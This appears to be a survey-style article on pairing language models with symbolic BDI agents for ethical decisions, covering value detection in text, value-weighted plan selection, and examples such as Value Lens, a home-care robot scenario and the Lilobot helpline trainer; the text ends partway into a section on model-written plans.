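# Language models as ethical judgment components in symbolic agents

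## Explicit ethical reasoning in agents and the place given to a language model

Machine ethics studies how computer systems can take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. In one family of recent designs, a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text, reads a description of the situation and identifies the values at stake, the rules that apply, or an action worth considering. A symbolic reasoner then makes the decision by deriving conclusions from explicitly stated facts and rules, and it can write out every step. Designers hope to combine the language model's broad coverage of human situations with a decision that an outsider can check.

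Attempts to write ethics down for machines are older than language models. In their survey of 48 ethical machines, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) describe the philosopher James Moor's scheme, which sorts agents into four kinds by how ethics enters them. An assembly-line robot that takes over someone's job has an ethical impact without reasoning about ethics. An airliner's autopilot is implicitly ethical, because its designers built it to bring passengers in safely. An explicit ethical agent has moral premises in its program or reasoning. A full ethical agent makes moral judgments and can justify them, and so far only humans qualify. Symbolic agents that use a language model for ethical judgment are explicit ethical agents. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that because an explicit ethical agent is not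 a full moral agent, its developer or deployer has to make sure that its reasoning is ethical, and needs some way to verify it.

In 2005 Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches to giving a machine moral premises, and the field still uses their terms. A top-down system applies an ethical theory or a set of human-written rules to each case. A bottom-up system learns from data, such as labelled examples, without anyone writing its rules. Authors describe hybrids differently. Dennis and Fisher describe systems that learn some of the inputs a theory needs, such as how good or bad each outcome would be, and then apply the theory top-down. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes top-down rules supplemented by observation of the context. A language model paired with a symbolic reasoner fits either description.

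### The BDI agent

Much research on symbolic agents builds on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, used an air-traffic system to explain why a program might need all three components. The system has to put arriving aircraft in order while the wind shifts, and it receives wind readings only from some aircraft at some places. It therefore needs beliefs, a store of information that it updates after each reading, and desires, a record of its objectives and their priorities. It also needs intentions, a record of the course it has chosen, because reconsidering everything at each step takes too long, while never reconsidering risks following a plan that no longer fits the situation. All three terms refer to parts of a program, and beliefs, for example, can be a variable,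 a database or a set of logical expressions. Beliefs are weaker than knowledge because they give only the likely state of the world, based on assumptions about the sensors that sometimes fail in practice.

The cycle that such an agent runs through has stayed much the same for three decades, according to de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*. In outline:

1. The agent perceives. It collects new readings from its sensors and any new goals.
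2. It updates its beliefs to fit the readings.
3. It picks a goal, or some other event, that calls for a response.
4. It searches its plan library for plans that serve the goal and suit its current beliefs, and commits to one of them.
5. It carries out the next step of a plan it has committed to, which may be an action in the world or a smaller goal, and starts again.

Programmers usually write the plan library in advance. Each entry, called a plan-rule, has a trigger, a context condition (the beliefs the agent must hold for the plan to be appropriate) and the plan itself. Take an invented case, a home-care robot with a camera, and two plan-rules for the event that a relative requests a picture of the resident's room:

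- If a relative requests a picture and the resident is undressed, ask the resident first.
- If a relative requests a picture and the resident is not undressed, send the picture.

When the store contains the belief that the resident is undressed, the first rule fires and the robot asks. When the store does not contain it, the outcome depends on the programming language. In many BDI languages, the store holds only positive facts, and the program treats "not undressed" as true whenever it cannot find or derive "undressed", which is called negation as failure. If the vision system fails to detect that the resident is undressed, the second rule therefore fires and the robot sends the picture, just as it would if the resident were fully dressed. Jason, a BDI language, also allows explicit negative facts, so a cautious programmer could require a positive report that the resident is dressed before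 the robot sends anything.

### Values, norms and principles in plan selection

The robot's rules protect privacy without containing the word. To reason about privacy, rather than just act in a way that respects it, the agent needs privacy represented explicitly in its program. Such a consideration can be represented as a value, a norm or a principle. A value is something people consider worth promoting, such as privacy or security, and an action can promote or demote it. A norm specifies what an agent must, may or must not do under stated conditions. A principle, such as beneficence (the duty to do good to others), is a general standard that someone has to interpret before it can decide a particular case.

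Publications distinguish less clearly between values, principles and norms. Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 articles in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* and found that authors often use "value" without defining it. *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support* (2022), which follows the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, treats norms as specific interpretations of values. On that view, "no picture of an undressed resident without consent" is a norm that interprets the value of privacy for the robot. Dennis and Fisher define an "abstract ethical principle" as a logical formula that the agent considers it unethical to make false or to let become false. Because a program can test such a formula, it is closer to a norm than to a principle like beneficence.

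All of this enters the cycle at the fourth step, where the agent must choose among plans that may suit the same goal. The simplest use of a norm is as a filter that removes every plan that would break it. But the filter can remove all the plans, and Morgan and Wyner report that agents may need a way to depart from a norm because the people who design norms cannot anticipate every situation. Dennis and Fisher added a ranking of how bad each violation is for an uncrewed aircraft, so that it can still choose when every plan violates something. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes a method that weighs the value of the goals a whole plan achieves against the penalties for the norms it breaks. An agent that chooses by values ranks the plans by which values each would promote or demote. An agent can use a principle only after someone has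 translated it into norms or values that the program can test.

### What hand-written rules leave out

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) calls a program of this kind a "glass box" to its developers. If the program contains the fact that rain is coming and the rule "if rain is predicted, take an umbrella", anyone can trace its advice to that fact and rule and edit either one. The program cannot answer a question that its rules don't cover. Adding rules means extracting them from human experts, largely by hand, which has limited such systems more than anything else.

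Even a short set of rules can have consequences its writers did not expect. Dennis and Fisher report a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants during a fire in the dark. Its reasoner applied the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad results, which among other things forbids using a bad result as the means to a good one. The developers assigned a utility of +10 to the occupants' safety and −1 to having the lights on, because lights consume resources. Turning on the lights would let the occupants see, leave and reach safety, for a total utility of +9. But the reasoner ruled out the evacuation because having the lights on was a bad result that served as a means to a good one.

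The model's developers could find the fault because the whole model fits on a page. They could not at first agree on a remedy, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards recording the consumption of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on, which takes the −1 off the path to safety. This changes the description of the situation without changing the doctrine. A reader can also find a second fault, which the developers do not discuss. The model lists the lights being on as the intended result of switching them on, but the same doctrine forbids intending a bad result.

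The smart home had only one fire and two possible actions, but in an open environment the designer of a rule-based system must decide in advance which rules to include and which facts they will mention. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, doubts that anyone can do this for unanticipated situations. He also raises a problem that adding rules would not solve. The laws of war require that harm be proportionate to the military aim. A programmer can write "proportionate" into a rule, but Nallur, writing before language models were common in agents, knew of no ethical governor (a module that blocks forbidden actions) that could infer whether a given response was proportionate. The missing step is grounding, which means deciding that a general term in a rule applies to a particular case. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, make the practical complaint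 that, in robot planning, writing ethical rules by hand takes much labour and the rules depend heavily on context.

A language model needs no such list. Given a paragraph about a carer, a camera and a half-open bathroom door, it can produce the word "privacy" even though nobody wrote a rule about bathroom doors. But unlike a glass-box system, it is opaque. What it learned from text is stored in billions of numerical weights, and Bădică and colleagues point out that nobody can correct it by entering a lasting fact, as they could in a database. It can also produce plausible but false answers. A model will give reasons for an answer on request, but these are also generated text and are not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the answer.

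*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that put machine learning into BDI or similar agents, 50 of which use language models. Of the 98, 81 deal with representing beliefs, planning, or both. Only seven deal with belief revision, the step at which an agent should detect that a new report contradicts its existing beliefs, and most of those seven convert sensor output into beliefs without resolving any conflict.

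### The jobs a model can do

In an ethical agent the model's share can be anything from a single label to the whole moral judgment.

| Job for the model | What it hands over | What the symbolic reasoner still does |
|---|---|---|
| Label the values at stake | Which values an action promotes or demotes | Weighs the values and chooses an action |
| Supply beliefs | Facts about the situation | Selects a plan whose conditions those facts meet |
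| Find the applicable norms | The rules that bear on the case | Works out what they require when taken together |
| Write rules | Norms that spell out a principle | Plans within those norms |
| Propose actions | Candidate actions or plans | Permits, ranks or rejects them |
| Pass verdicts | A judgment that an act is right or wrong | Reconciles the verdicts with one another |

A symbolic agent delegates the most ethical judgment when the language model supplies moral conclusions, because the reasoner can then only test whether they are consistent. Using the model to label text appears to delegate less, but small choices about the labels still matter. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a detector that takes a sentence and the name of a value and returns 1 if the sentence agrees with the value, −1 if it goes against it and 0 if it is neutral. The paper then counts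 both 0 and −1 as absence of the value. This is harmless for the paper's purpose of measuring whether a prompt brings certain values into a model's text. But an agent that chose its actions from these merged labels could not distinguish an action that has no effect on someone's privacy from one that invades it.

Using a neural network to supply beliefs raises a related problem. A standard BDI agent either holds a belief or doesn't, but a network's output is uncertain, and Agiollo and Omicini warn that networks can also be overconfident. Someone has to decide how certain an output must be before the agent adds it as a belief. Some BDI languages support graded or probabilistic beliefs, but a plan-rule must still either fire or not fire.

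Agents had a recognition step, which turns a situation into the labels or facts that the reasoner uses, before language models were used for it. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes an agent for which ethicists judged pairs of actions and a learning program generalised their judgments into a rule of preference. When the agent ran, a decision tree turned a set of yes-or-no perceptions into scores for how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, and the rule sorted the actions by those scores. People can inspect the recognition step of this hybrid design by reading the perceptions and the branches of the tree, but the step misses anything that the fixed set of perceptions leaves out. A language model accepts any description but has no decision tree that people can inspect.

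It also matters when the model is used. *Principles2Plan* uses it at design time. A domain expert supplies the planning problem and some principles, the model drafts rules, and the user can review and prioritise them before the planner runs. A mistake in such a rule recurs in every plan made with it, but a person has had the chance to catch it. A model used at run time makes a new judgment for each decision, so a mistake affects only that decision, but usually nobody sees it before the agent acts. Many designs need work at both stages. GRACE, the architecture in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), keeps a general theory of reasons, which includes default rules that hold unless a stronger consideration defeats them. It combines this theory with current observations to derive a new model of the reasons in each situation. Careful review at design time does not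 remove the need for judgment at run time. Even if people have agreed on a rule against recording sensitive data, something must still determine, while the agent runs, whether a letter on the kitchen table is sensitive.

Dennis and Fisher recount an older experiment that shows how much can be proved about an ethical governor. A robot could intercept a person who was walking towards danger, and the governor compared the possible interventions by Asimov's three laws of robotics, which served as a test code despite their known faults. A simulator evaluated each option, for instance by how far it would keep the person from the danger, and the governor took the results as beliefs. The researchers ran the governor through every possible combination of these evaluations for two or three options, and proved that it chose an option that broke the third law only when all the others broke the first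 or the second. The proof holds even when the evaluations are false, so if the simulator ranks the wrong path as safer, the governor chooses that path by valid reasoning.

If a language model replaces the simulator, the evaluations become judgments about privacy, harm or consent, which nobody can settle by measuring a distance. The decision trace, which records the facts, rules and priorities from which the reasoner derived its decision, will still list these judgments as facts. Since a reasoner's conclusion is only as good as the facts it receives, this raises the questions of who is responsible for those facts and how an outsider would discover that one of them was wrong.

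## Value labels from text and a weighted choice between actions

An agent that chooses by values needs a weight for each value and a way to tell which values each possible action would promote or demote. In earlier agents of this kind, a person listed the effects of each action in advance. Researchers at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid want a program to work out these effects from a written description of the action. They have published two papers on detecting values in text with language models, and another on an agent that weighs detected values and picks an action. That agent used an older kind of detector, and the group is still working on connecting its language-model detector to a decision model.

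### Schwartz's theory of values

The detector and the agent both use the theory of values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. Schwartz defined values as beliefs about desirable goals or ways of behaving that hold across situations and guide how people judge actions, people and events. He identified ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

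Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, have related motives, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. The circle has four wedges. Openness to change, which includes self-direction, lies opposite conservation, which includes security. Self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, lies opposite self-transcendence, which includes benevolence and universalism. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the ten values into 19, splitting security, for example, into personal and societal security.

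*Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have replicated the theory in over 200 samples from 80 countries. But people who share a value can connect it with different actions. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of protecting the environment, which people in Brazil associate with saving water and people in the UK with recycling. A program can take a list of values and their relations from the theory, but it needs something else to connect those values to a particular action.

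### From a theory to labels

de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski (2025), in *Value Lens*, use three language models that run one after another:

1. The specification model receives academic articles about a value theory, in this case two on Schwartz's. It produces a structured file with each value's name, description, group, tags (keywords) and examples. Experts then correct the file and add to it.
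2. The labelling model receives the file and a text, and lists the values that the text refers to, explicitly or implicitly.
3. The grading model receives the labelled text and a scale. It grades how far the text supports or resists each listed value, and writes a justification.

The scale runs from strong support to strong resistance, with mild support, neutral and mild resistance in between. Two further grades cover texts that change the meaning of a value without supporting or opposing it ("reframing") and texts that are purely technical or descriptive ("no values").

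The successor in *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text* (de la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski, 2026) keeps the three models. It adds an interface for inspecting the results and a coordinating program that updates the specification whenever the source articles change. Expert review of the specification, a fixed step in the 2025 version, is now optional. The specification is the only part of the detector that a person can read and correct before the detector processes any text, and a mistake in it can affect every later label.

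The 2026 paper illustrates the process with a short text whose writer used to want to climb the corporate ladder. The writer now finds that "personal fulfilment matters more than titles or paychecks" and that success means balance and happiness. With Llama 4 as the labelling model, the detector produced this result:

| Value | Evidence in the text | Grade | Justification, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
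| Achievement | Climbing the ladder "used to be my goal" | Mild resistance | The text presents the ambition as a former goal that fulfilment has replaced |
| Self-direction | Fulfilment "matters more"; "balance and happiness" | Strong support | The text puts personal growth and autonomy above external achievements |

A reader who disagrees with this result can identify specific points to dispute. Strong support on the scale requires a text that fervently defends a value with emotional, moral and logical urgency, but these two sentences are calm. The justification mentions autonomy, but the text does not. The specification lists "success" as a tag for achievement, and because the writer redefines success, "reframing" would fit at least as well as mild resistance. Another reader might take "happiness" as a sign of hedonism, which the detector did not list. Whether a model's written justification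 describes how it reached the grade is a separate question about what an audit can recover.

A harder problem for an agent is that the scale grades a text's attitude to a value, which can differ from an action's effect on that value. *Value Lens* instructs the grading model to look at emphasis, emotional tone, framing and repetition, which are good clues to what the writer of an editorial cares about. But the sentence "The robot sends the relative a picture of the resident undressed" has a factual tone, so by the wording of the scale it should receive "neutral" for any value it touches, although the action harms the resident's privacy. An indignant description of the same action would receive a different grade, so whoever writes the descriptions influences the choice, even if every statement in them is true.

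### How often the labels match those of experts

Both papers tested the labelling step on Touché24-ValueEval, a dataset built for a 2024 competition in detecting values. The full dataset has 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. Specialists in values research marked which of the 19 values each sentence expressed and whether it presented the value as attained or constrained. In *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024*, Yunis (2024) illustrates the difference with two sentences about families who lost relatives in the Troubles in Northern Ireland. The first describes the families' campaign for justice and is labelled universalism attained. The second describes a relative who had hoped for justice that never came and is labelled universalism constrained.

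The researchers took 7,600 of the 59,662 texts with published labels, removed the labels and had each model supply its own. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the experts', and recall is the share of the experts' labels that the model found. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low, and micro F1 pools all the labels before computing it. De la Cruz and colleagues report these results for five open models:

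| Model | Micro F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.3406 | 27.5% | 44.8% |
| gpt-oss | 0.3359 | 34.0% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3275 | 24.8% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.3227 | 34.7% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 | 0.3216 | 39.1% | 27.5% |

Llama 4 found the most expert labels but missed more than half of them, and about three of every four labels it assigned did not match the experts' labels. Qwen3 assigned fewer labels and missed almost three quarters of the experts' labels. Randomness did not cause these errors, at least for Gemma 3. Raising its temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies, from 0 to 1 changed its F1-score by no more than 0.0015 in any of three runs. Stronger models have appeared since, so the results from these five models do not set an upper limit on the design's performance.

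de la Cruz and colleagues conclude from the narrow spread of scores that the architecture matters more than the choice of model. The experiment cannot establish this, because it did not include the same models without the architecture, and the paper leaves such comparisons to future work. Similar scores could also come from the dataset, if every model runs into the same disputed labels. One entry in the competition offers a rough comparison. A team gave GPT-4o the 19 value descriptions from the annotators' guide and asked it to choose at most one value per sentence. It scored 0.25 on macro F1, which averages the scores of the 19 values and so counts rare values as much as common ones. Value Lens reached 0.301 on the same measure, but on different texts.

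*Value Lens* also ranks its system third of seven by micro F1, with 0.328. However, Kiesel and colleagues scored the competition entries in that ranking by macro F1 and on a separate test set. Value Lens would also rank third by its macro F1, but the scores would still come from different texts.

The 7,600 test texts may include only sentences in which experts found at least one value. *Value Lens* describes them as the validation part of the dataset, but that part contains about a fifth of the 74,231 sentences, or roughly 14,800. Experts found a value in 51.2% of all the sentences, and 51.2% of 14,800 is about 7,600. If the researchers removed the other sentences, the test did not measure how often the detector finds values in a text that has none, which is a difficult part of the task.

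### How far people agree

A low score against expert labels is harder to interpret because the experts did not agree closely with one another. Scharfbillig and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.546 for the ten basic values and 0.486 for the 19 values, both below the 0.667 that researchers often use as a minimum. For the 19 values, it ranged from 0.340 among the German annotators to 0.680 among the Greek ones. These figures cover only pairs of passages that overlapped by at least half their words, so they leave out cases where one expert saw a value and the other saw none.

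Annotators disagreed, for example, about how to label a passage on a plan to relax a test for school bus drivers so that more qualified drivers could take children to school safely. One chose universalism (concern for others), and another chose societal security. An agent that gave security a weight of 0.6 and universalism a weight of 0.2 would count the same benefit three times as heavily under the second label.

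Senior experts settled such disagreements before the dataset's release, following written guidelines and earlier decisions. The guidelines also included an instruction for annotators to look for the dominant value in ambiguous passages, and most sentences ended up with one label or none. This makes the detector's measured precision lower than it would be if any defensible label counted as correct, because each extra plausible value a model lists counts as an error.

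Other studies suggest that agreement depends on the task and the text. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled 1,000 short Russian texts, with each person choosing one of the ten values per text, and the two choices matched for 62.4% of the texts. Two language models had earlier agreed on a label for each text, and at least one of the two annotators chose that label for 95% of the texts, so a text can have more than one reasonable label. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, two annotators agreed closely on which values were present in 240 texts and on the stance towards them. Their Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.81. GPT-4o wrote those texts, and a model's prose may express values more plainly than a news report does.

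Disputed labels probably explain only part of the detector's errors, since its scores also vary widely between values. De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues report F1-scores of 0.69 for universalism towards nature and 0.53 for conformity to rules, but only 0.16 for self-direction of thought and 0.10 for personal security. A home-care robot would need to recognise those last two values almost every day.

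The dataset could also have tested whether the detector distinguishes support from resistance, because its attained and constrained labels closely match those two categories. Neither paper reports such a test, and the 2026 paper leaves human validation of the scale to future work. In the competition, the best systems reached a macro F1 of 0.83 when distinguishing attained from constrained values, compared with 0.52 for random guessing. Kiesel and colleagues scored this distinction only for values that the experts had found, so missing a value did not lower a system's score.

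An agent would also apply the detector to a different kind of text from the one it was trained on. The best system from the previous year's competition scored 0.56 on short arguments. Without retraining, it scored 0.20 on the 2024 news articles and manifestos, below a simple baseline trained on the new data. Kiesel and colleagues conclude that value detectors do not yet work reliably across genres. A list of actions open to a robot is another genre, and other tests of moral recognition in language models also raise doubts about their reliability in unfamiliar cases.

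### Weighing the labels

*On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making* (Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez, 2025) presents the agent that uses value labels to choose between actions. The agent detects values with BERT, an older and much smaller language model that encodes text but does not generate it. The researchers added a classification layer and trained it on the ValuesML data, the same collection of news and manifestos. For each action, the detector outputs 19 numbers, one per value, without any justification. A number is positive if the action promotes the value and negative if the action demotes it.

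The agent's value system starts with a weight for each value. Because Schwartz's theory treats values as related, the agent also computes the importance of groups of values. For two values a and b with weights w(a) and w(b), the formula is:

importance of {a, b} = w(a) + w(b) + c × w(a) × w(b)

The interaction term c is +0.25 if the values belong to opposite wedges of the circle, 0 if their wedges are adjacent and −0.25 if they share a wedge. A larger group has one such term for every pair. Someone who prizes power probably prizes achievement too, so the negative term keeps the agent from counting nearly the same preference twice. Few people prize both power and universalism, so an action that serves both gets a small bonus. The agent then scales all the importances by a common factor, which doesn't change how it ranks the actions.

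The agent combines the importances with the detector's numbers using the Choquet integral, a form of weighted sum that accounts for groups of values. Suppose security has a weight of 0.6 and self-direction a weight of 0.5. They lie in opposite wedges, so their joint importance is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 1.175. If an action promotes security by 0.8 and self-direction by 0.5, it promotes both by at least 0.5. Multiplying this shared part by the joint importance gives 0.5 × 1.175 = 0.5875. The remaining 0.3 applies only to security, and multiplying it by security's weight gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The total is 0.7675, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary weighted sum.

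The agent calculates an action's alignment by computing an integral over the values the action promotes and subtracting an integral over the values it demotes. The agent can choose the action with the highest alignment, or accept every action whose alignment is positive.

Checking this arithmetic by hand reveals two features that the paper does not discuss. First, the agent handles promoted and demoted values separately, so the interaction term never applies between a value that an action promotes and one that it demotes, even though opposing values usually conflict in this way, as when an action makes someone safer by restricting their freedom. Second, the interaction term can increase the effect of a false label. According to *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), detectors typically predict each value separately or group values in a fixed hierarchy, and leave the geometry of Schwartz's circle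 implicit. If a detector wrongly adds self-direction to an action that promotes only security, the agent adds the weighted score for self-direction and then a bonus for serving opposite values.

### A missed demotion

For example, a home-care robot might have to decide what to do when a resident wants to go out at night. It can lock the front door (action A) or leave it unlocked and offer to go with the resident (action B). The weights before scaling are again 0.6 for security and 0.5 for self-direction. The effects are invented for illustration.

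| Action and detector result | Effect on security | Effect on self-direction | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the demotion detected | +0.8 | −0.5 | 0.48 − 0.25 = 0.23 |
| B | none | +0.6 | 0.30 |
| A, with the demotion missed | +0.8 | none detected | 0.48 |

When both actions are described correctly, B scores 0.30 and A scores 0.23, so the door stays unlocked. If the detector misses the demotion of self-direction, A's score rises to 0.48 and the robot locks the resident in, even though the arithmetic is correct. Underestimating the demotion can also reverse the decision, because the two actions tie at an estimate of 0.36 and A scores higher at anything below that.

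A change in the weights can also reverse the choice. If the weight of self-direction fell from 0.5 to 0.43, the robot would lock the door even with the demotion detected. But someone chose that weight and wrote it down, so the resident or a relative can see it and argue that it should be higher. When the demotion is missed, the decision trace contains no false number to challenge. It correctly records that A promotes security but has no entry for self-direction. The 2026 detector's evidence and justifications would not supply the missing entry, because the grading model assesses only the values that the labelling model has listed.

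Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez encountered a problem of this kind in their own simulation. Agents voted in a UK parliamentary election between the Labour Party and the Conservative Party, using one text per party that summarised its ideology. The detector found that the Conservative text demoted some values but found no demotions in the Labour text, so agents without a strong ideological profile tended to vote Labour. The researchers report this skew and suggest improving the detector.

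The alignments of two model voters show the effect. The left-wing voter had an alignment of 0.0727 with Labour and 0.0265 with the Conservatives, and the right-wing voter had 0.0636 and 0.0924. Both voted as expected, but the right-wing voter's alignment with Labour was almost as high as the left-wing voter's. Labour had no demotions to subtract, so no agent could have a negative alignment with it, whatever the agent's values.

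The training data may have contributed. Scharfbillig and colleagues found that annotators marked values other than security as attained more often than constrained, and their guidelines favoured "attained" in ambiguous cases. For most values, a detector trained on these labels therefore has fewer examples of constraint than of attainment. A summary of a party's ideology is also likely to focus on what the party supports. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez do not test either explanation.

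The researchers then created 200 agents by slightly varying the two model voters' weights, and 98% voted the same way as the voter they came from. Small changes in the weights therefore seldom changed the vote, but this is weak evidence that the agents judge the parties well. The researchers had built the left-wing profile from known correlations between values and voting, and assumed the opposite correlations for the right-wing one. All 200 agents, and another 250 with random weights, also relied on the same two sets of detected values, so a mistake in either set affected every vote.

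Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez suggest that automatic detection could remove the bias that a human annotator might introduce. However, their detector learned from human annotators, so it can reproduce those annotators' biases. A user also cannot question it as they could question a person who had listed the effects of each action. Other researchers at the university are working on the weights. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer an agent's value system instead of having someone write it down. If the robot's weights also came from a learning program, the resident could still see the 0.5 beside self-direction, but nobody would have chosen that weight.

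## Beliefs and plans for a BDI agent that chooses by values

To choose by values, a BDI agent needs a way to rank the plans whose conditions hold. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) built one without a language model, for a robot that orders and serves meals to an elderly person. Other researchers have since used language models to supply a BDI agent's beliefs or write its plans.

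### Ranking plans by neglected values

The voting agent from Madrid gives each value a fixed weight. Cranefield and colleagues wanted priorities that shift with circumstances, so that someone who is trying to lose weight can still eat cake on a birthday. Their agent stores a target for each value and a "value state", which is the current level of satisfaction. The target stays constant, while the value state decays if nothing promotes the value for some time. The programmer also sets a salience, which is how much the value matters for the goal at hand. The importance of a value is then:

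importance = salience × (max{target − state, 0})²

A value at or above its target has no importance. The formula squares each shortfall, so one shortfall of 20 points counts twice as much as two of 10. The agent looks for the course of action that leaves the smallest total importance across all values.

The agent predicts how a course of action will change the value states from annotations that the programmer attaches to each action or plan, such as "Desire: +20" for choosing pizza. Goals and plans form a tree in which a goal branches into alternative plans and a plan branches into the subgoals it must achieve. For any goal that the programmer marks for value-based reasoning, a constraint solver adds up the effects along the possible routes through the tree and returns the best route. Because the solver compares whole routes, health affects both the choice of food and the choice between walking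 and driving to fetch it.

In the researchers' example, all four values have a target of 100 and equal salience. Desire is at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. The table gives each meal's effects and, in the last column, the result of applying the formula to them with a salience of 1.

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total importance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
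| Pizza from a local company | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza, but the frozen meal scores much better under their published formula and numbers. Desire is already above its target, so the extra pleasure of pizza doesn't count, and the frozen meal does better on the other three values. A misprint could explain the mismatch, or the code may have differed from the formula. The paper lists every effect and target, so readers can find the problem with a calculator.

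The researchers tested the method only on this scenario and left the use of values to explain an agent's behaviour for future work. They assume that opposing values are never both important at the same time. The formula still works without this assumption, which excludes many ethical dilemmas, such as whether to protect someone by limiting their freedom.

Annotated plans are still in use. *VEsNA-Pro* (Gatti, Casale and colleagues, 2026) annotates plans with personality traits so that video-game characters with the same plan library behave differently. Each character picks the plan that best matches its current temperament, and the developer chooses how to measure the match. Suppose a character has a conscientiousness of 0.3 and must choose between a plan marked 0.3 and a plan marked 1.0. A measure of numerical closeness scores them 1 and 0.65, so the character picks the plan marked 0.3. A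 measure based on the dot product, which rewards agreement in direction, scores them 0.545 and 0.65, so the character picks the plan marked 1.0. People can therefore dispute the formula that ranks the plans as well as the numbers that go into it.

### Beliefs from a trainee's messages

Lilobot is a BDI agent that plays a bullied child so that new volunteers at De Kindertelefoon, the Dutch children's helpline, can practise counselling by chat. Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025), in *Controlled Yet Natural*, added a language model to it because the original version often failed to understand complex sentences. When a trainee writes to the new version, it works as follows:

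1. A program compares the message with over 2,000 labelled examples and puts the closest ones into the model's prompt.
2. The model picks the intent that best matches the message, or answers "unknown".
3. The intent changes the child's beliefs by a mapping that people wrote in advance. "How does that make you feel?" matches an intent for asking about feelings, which strengthens the child's belief that the trainee can be trusted.
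4. The BDI program selects a reply with four example wordings, and the model writes its own version of them.

The model affects beliefs only by choosing an intent from a fixed list. An outsider who thinks a question about feelings shouldn't raise the child's trust can find the link between the two and change it.

The researchers tested the recognition step with 12 messages that expressed 14 intents from a list of 38. The language model recognised all 14, the older rule-based system recognised 12, and the median for four human coders was 13. This is a good result, but the test was so small that a model that got one intent in ten wrong would still have about a 23% chance of recognising all 14. Every test message had a matching intent, so the test did not show how often the model would assign an intent to a message that fits none of them.

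When the model returns "unknown", a component called the bypass has it write a reply directly, where the original Lilobot would have given a stock reply based on the child's current desire. No intent then reaches the BDI program, so the message does not update the child's beliefs. This keeps the conversation going in a training exercise, but in a care robot the same arrangement would take the symbolic reasoner out of the decision when a person wrote something the designers had not foreseen.

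In a second study, 37 people recruited online talked to both versions for 15 minutes each. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated human-like behaviour at 0.79 on average for the version with the language model and 0.35 for the rule-based one. Of the 37, 26 preferred the version with the language model. These ratings concern how believable the child was, and the study did not measure whether the agent's beliefs were correct during the conversations.

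In *Exploring Text-Generating Large Language Models (LLMs) for Emotion Recognition*, Pico, Vivancos and colleagues (2024) asked nine models, including GPT-3.5 and several small open models, to classify the emotion in an exchange, given a dialogue and a list of emotions. They wanted to turn the answer into a belief that an agent could use to adapt its behaviour. Al Owayyed and colleagues, who cite this work, call the results promising.

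In a later study, *Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models*, Pajón-Sanmartín, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model for emotion recognition and achieved scores above 70%. They found that large language models performed better only with structured prompts and with the emotions merged into groups. Merging is a drawback for a BDI agent. If fear and shame were in one group, for example, a plan written for a frightened person would also run for an ashamed one.

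A model can also affect plan selection without adding a belief. Bădică and colleagues describe NatBDI, a design that stores beliefs as ordinary sentences and writes plan conditions in a restricted form of natural language. A language model then judges whether the beliefs imply a plan's condition, a step that a standard BDI agent carries out by logic. Developers can read all the sentences, but the agent relies on the model for another judgment.

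### Plans written by a model

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) allows a generative model to propose beliefs and plans, but requires the agent's architecture to adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) tried this for plans, using AgentSpeak, the language on which Jason is based. They built their prototype in JaKtA, another language of the same family.

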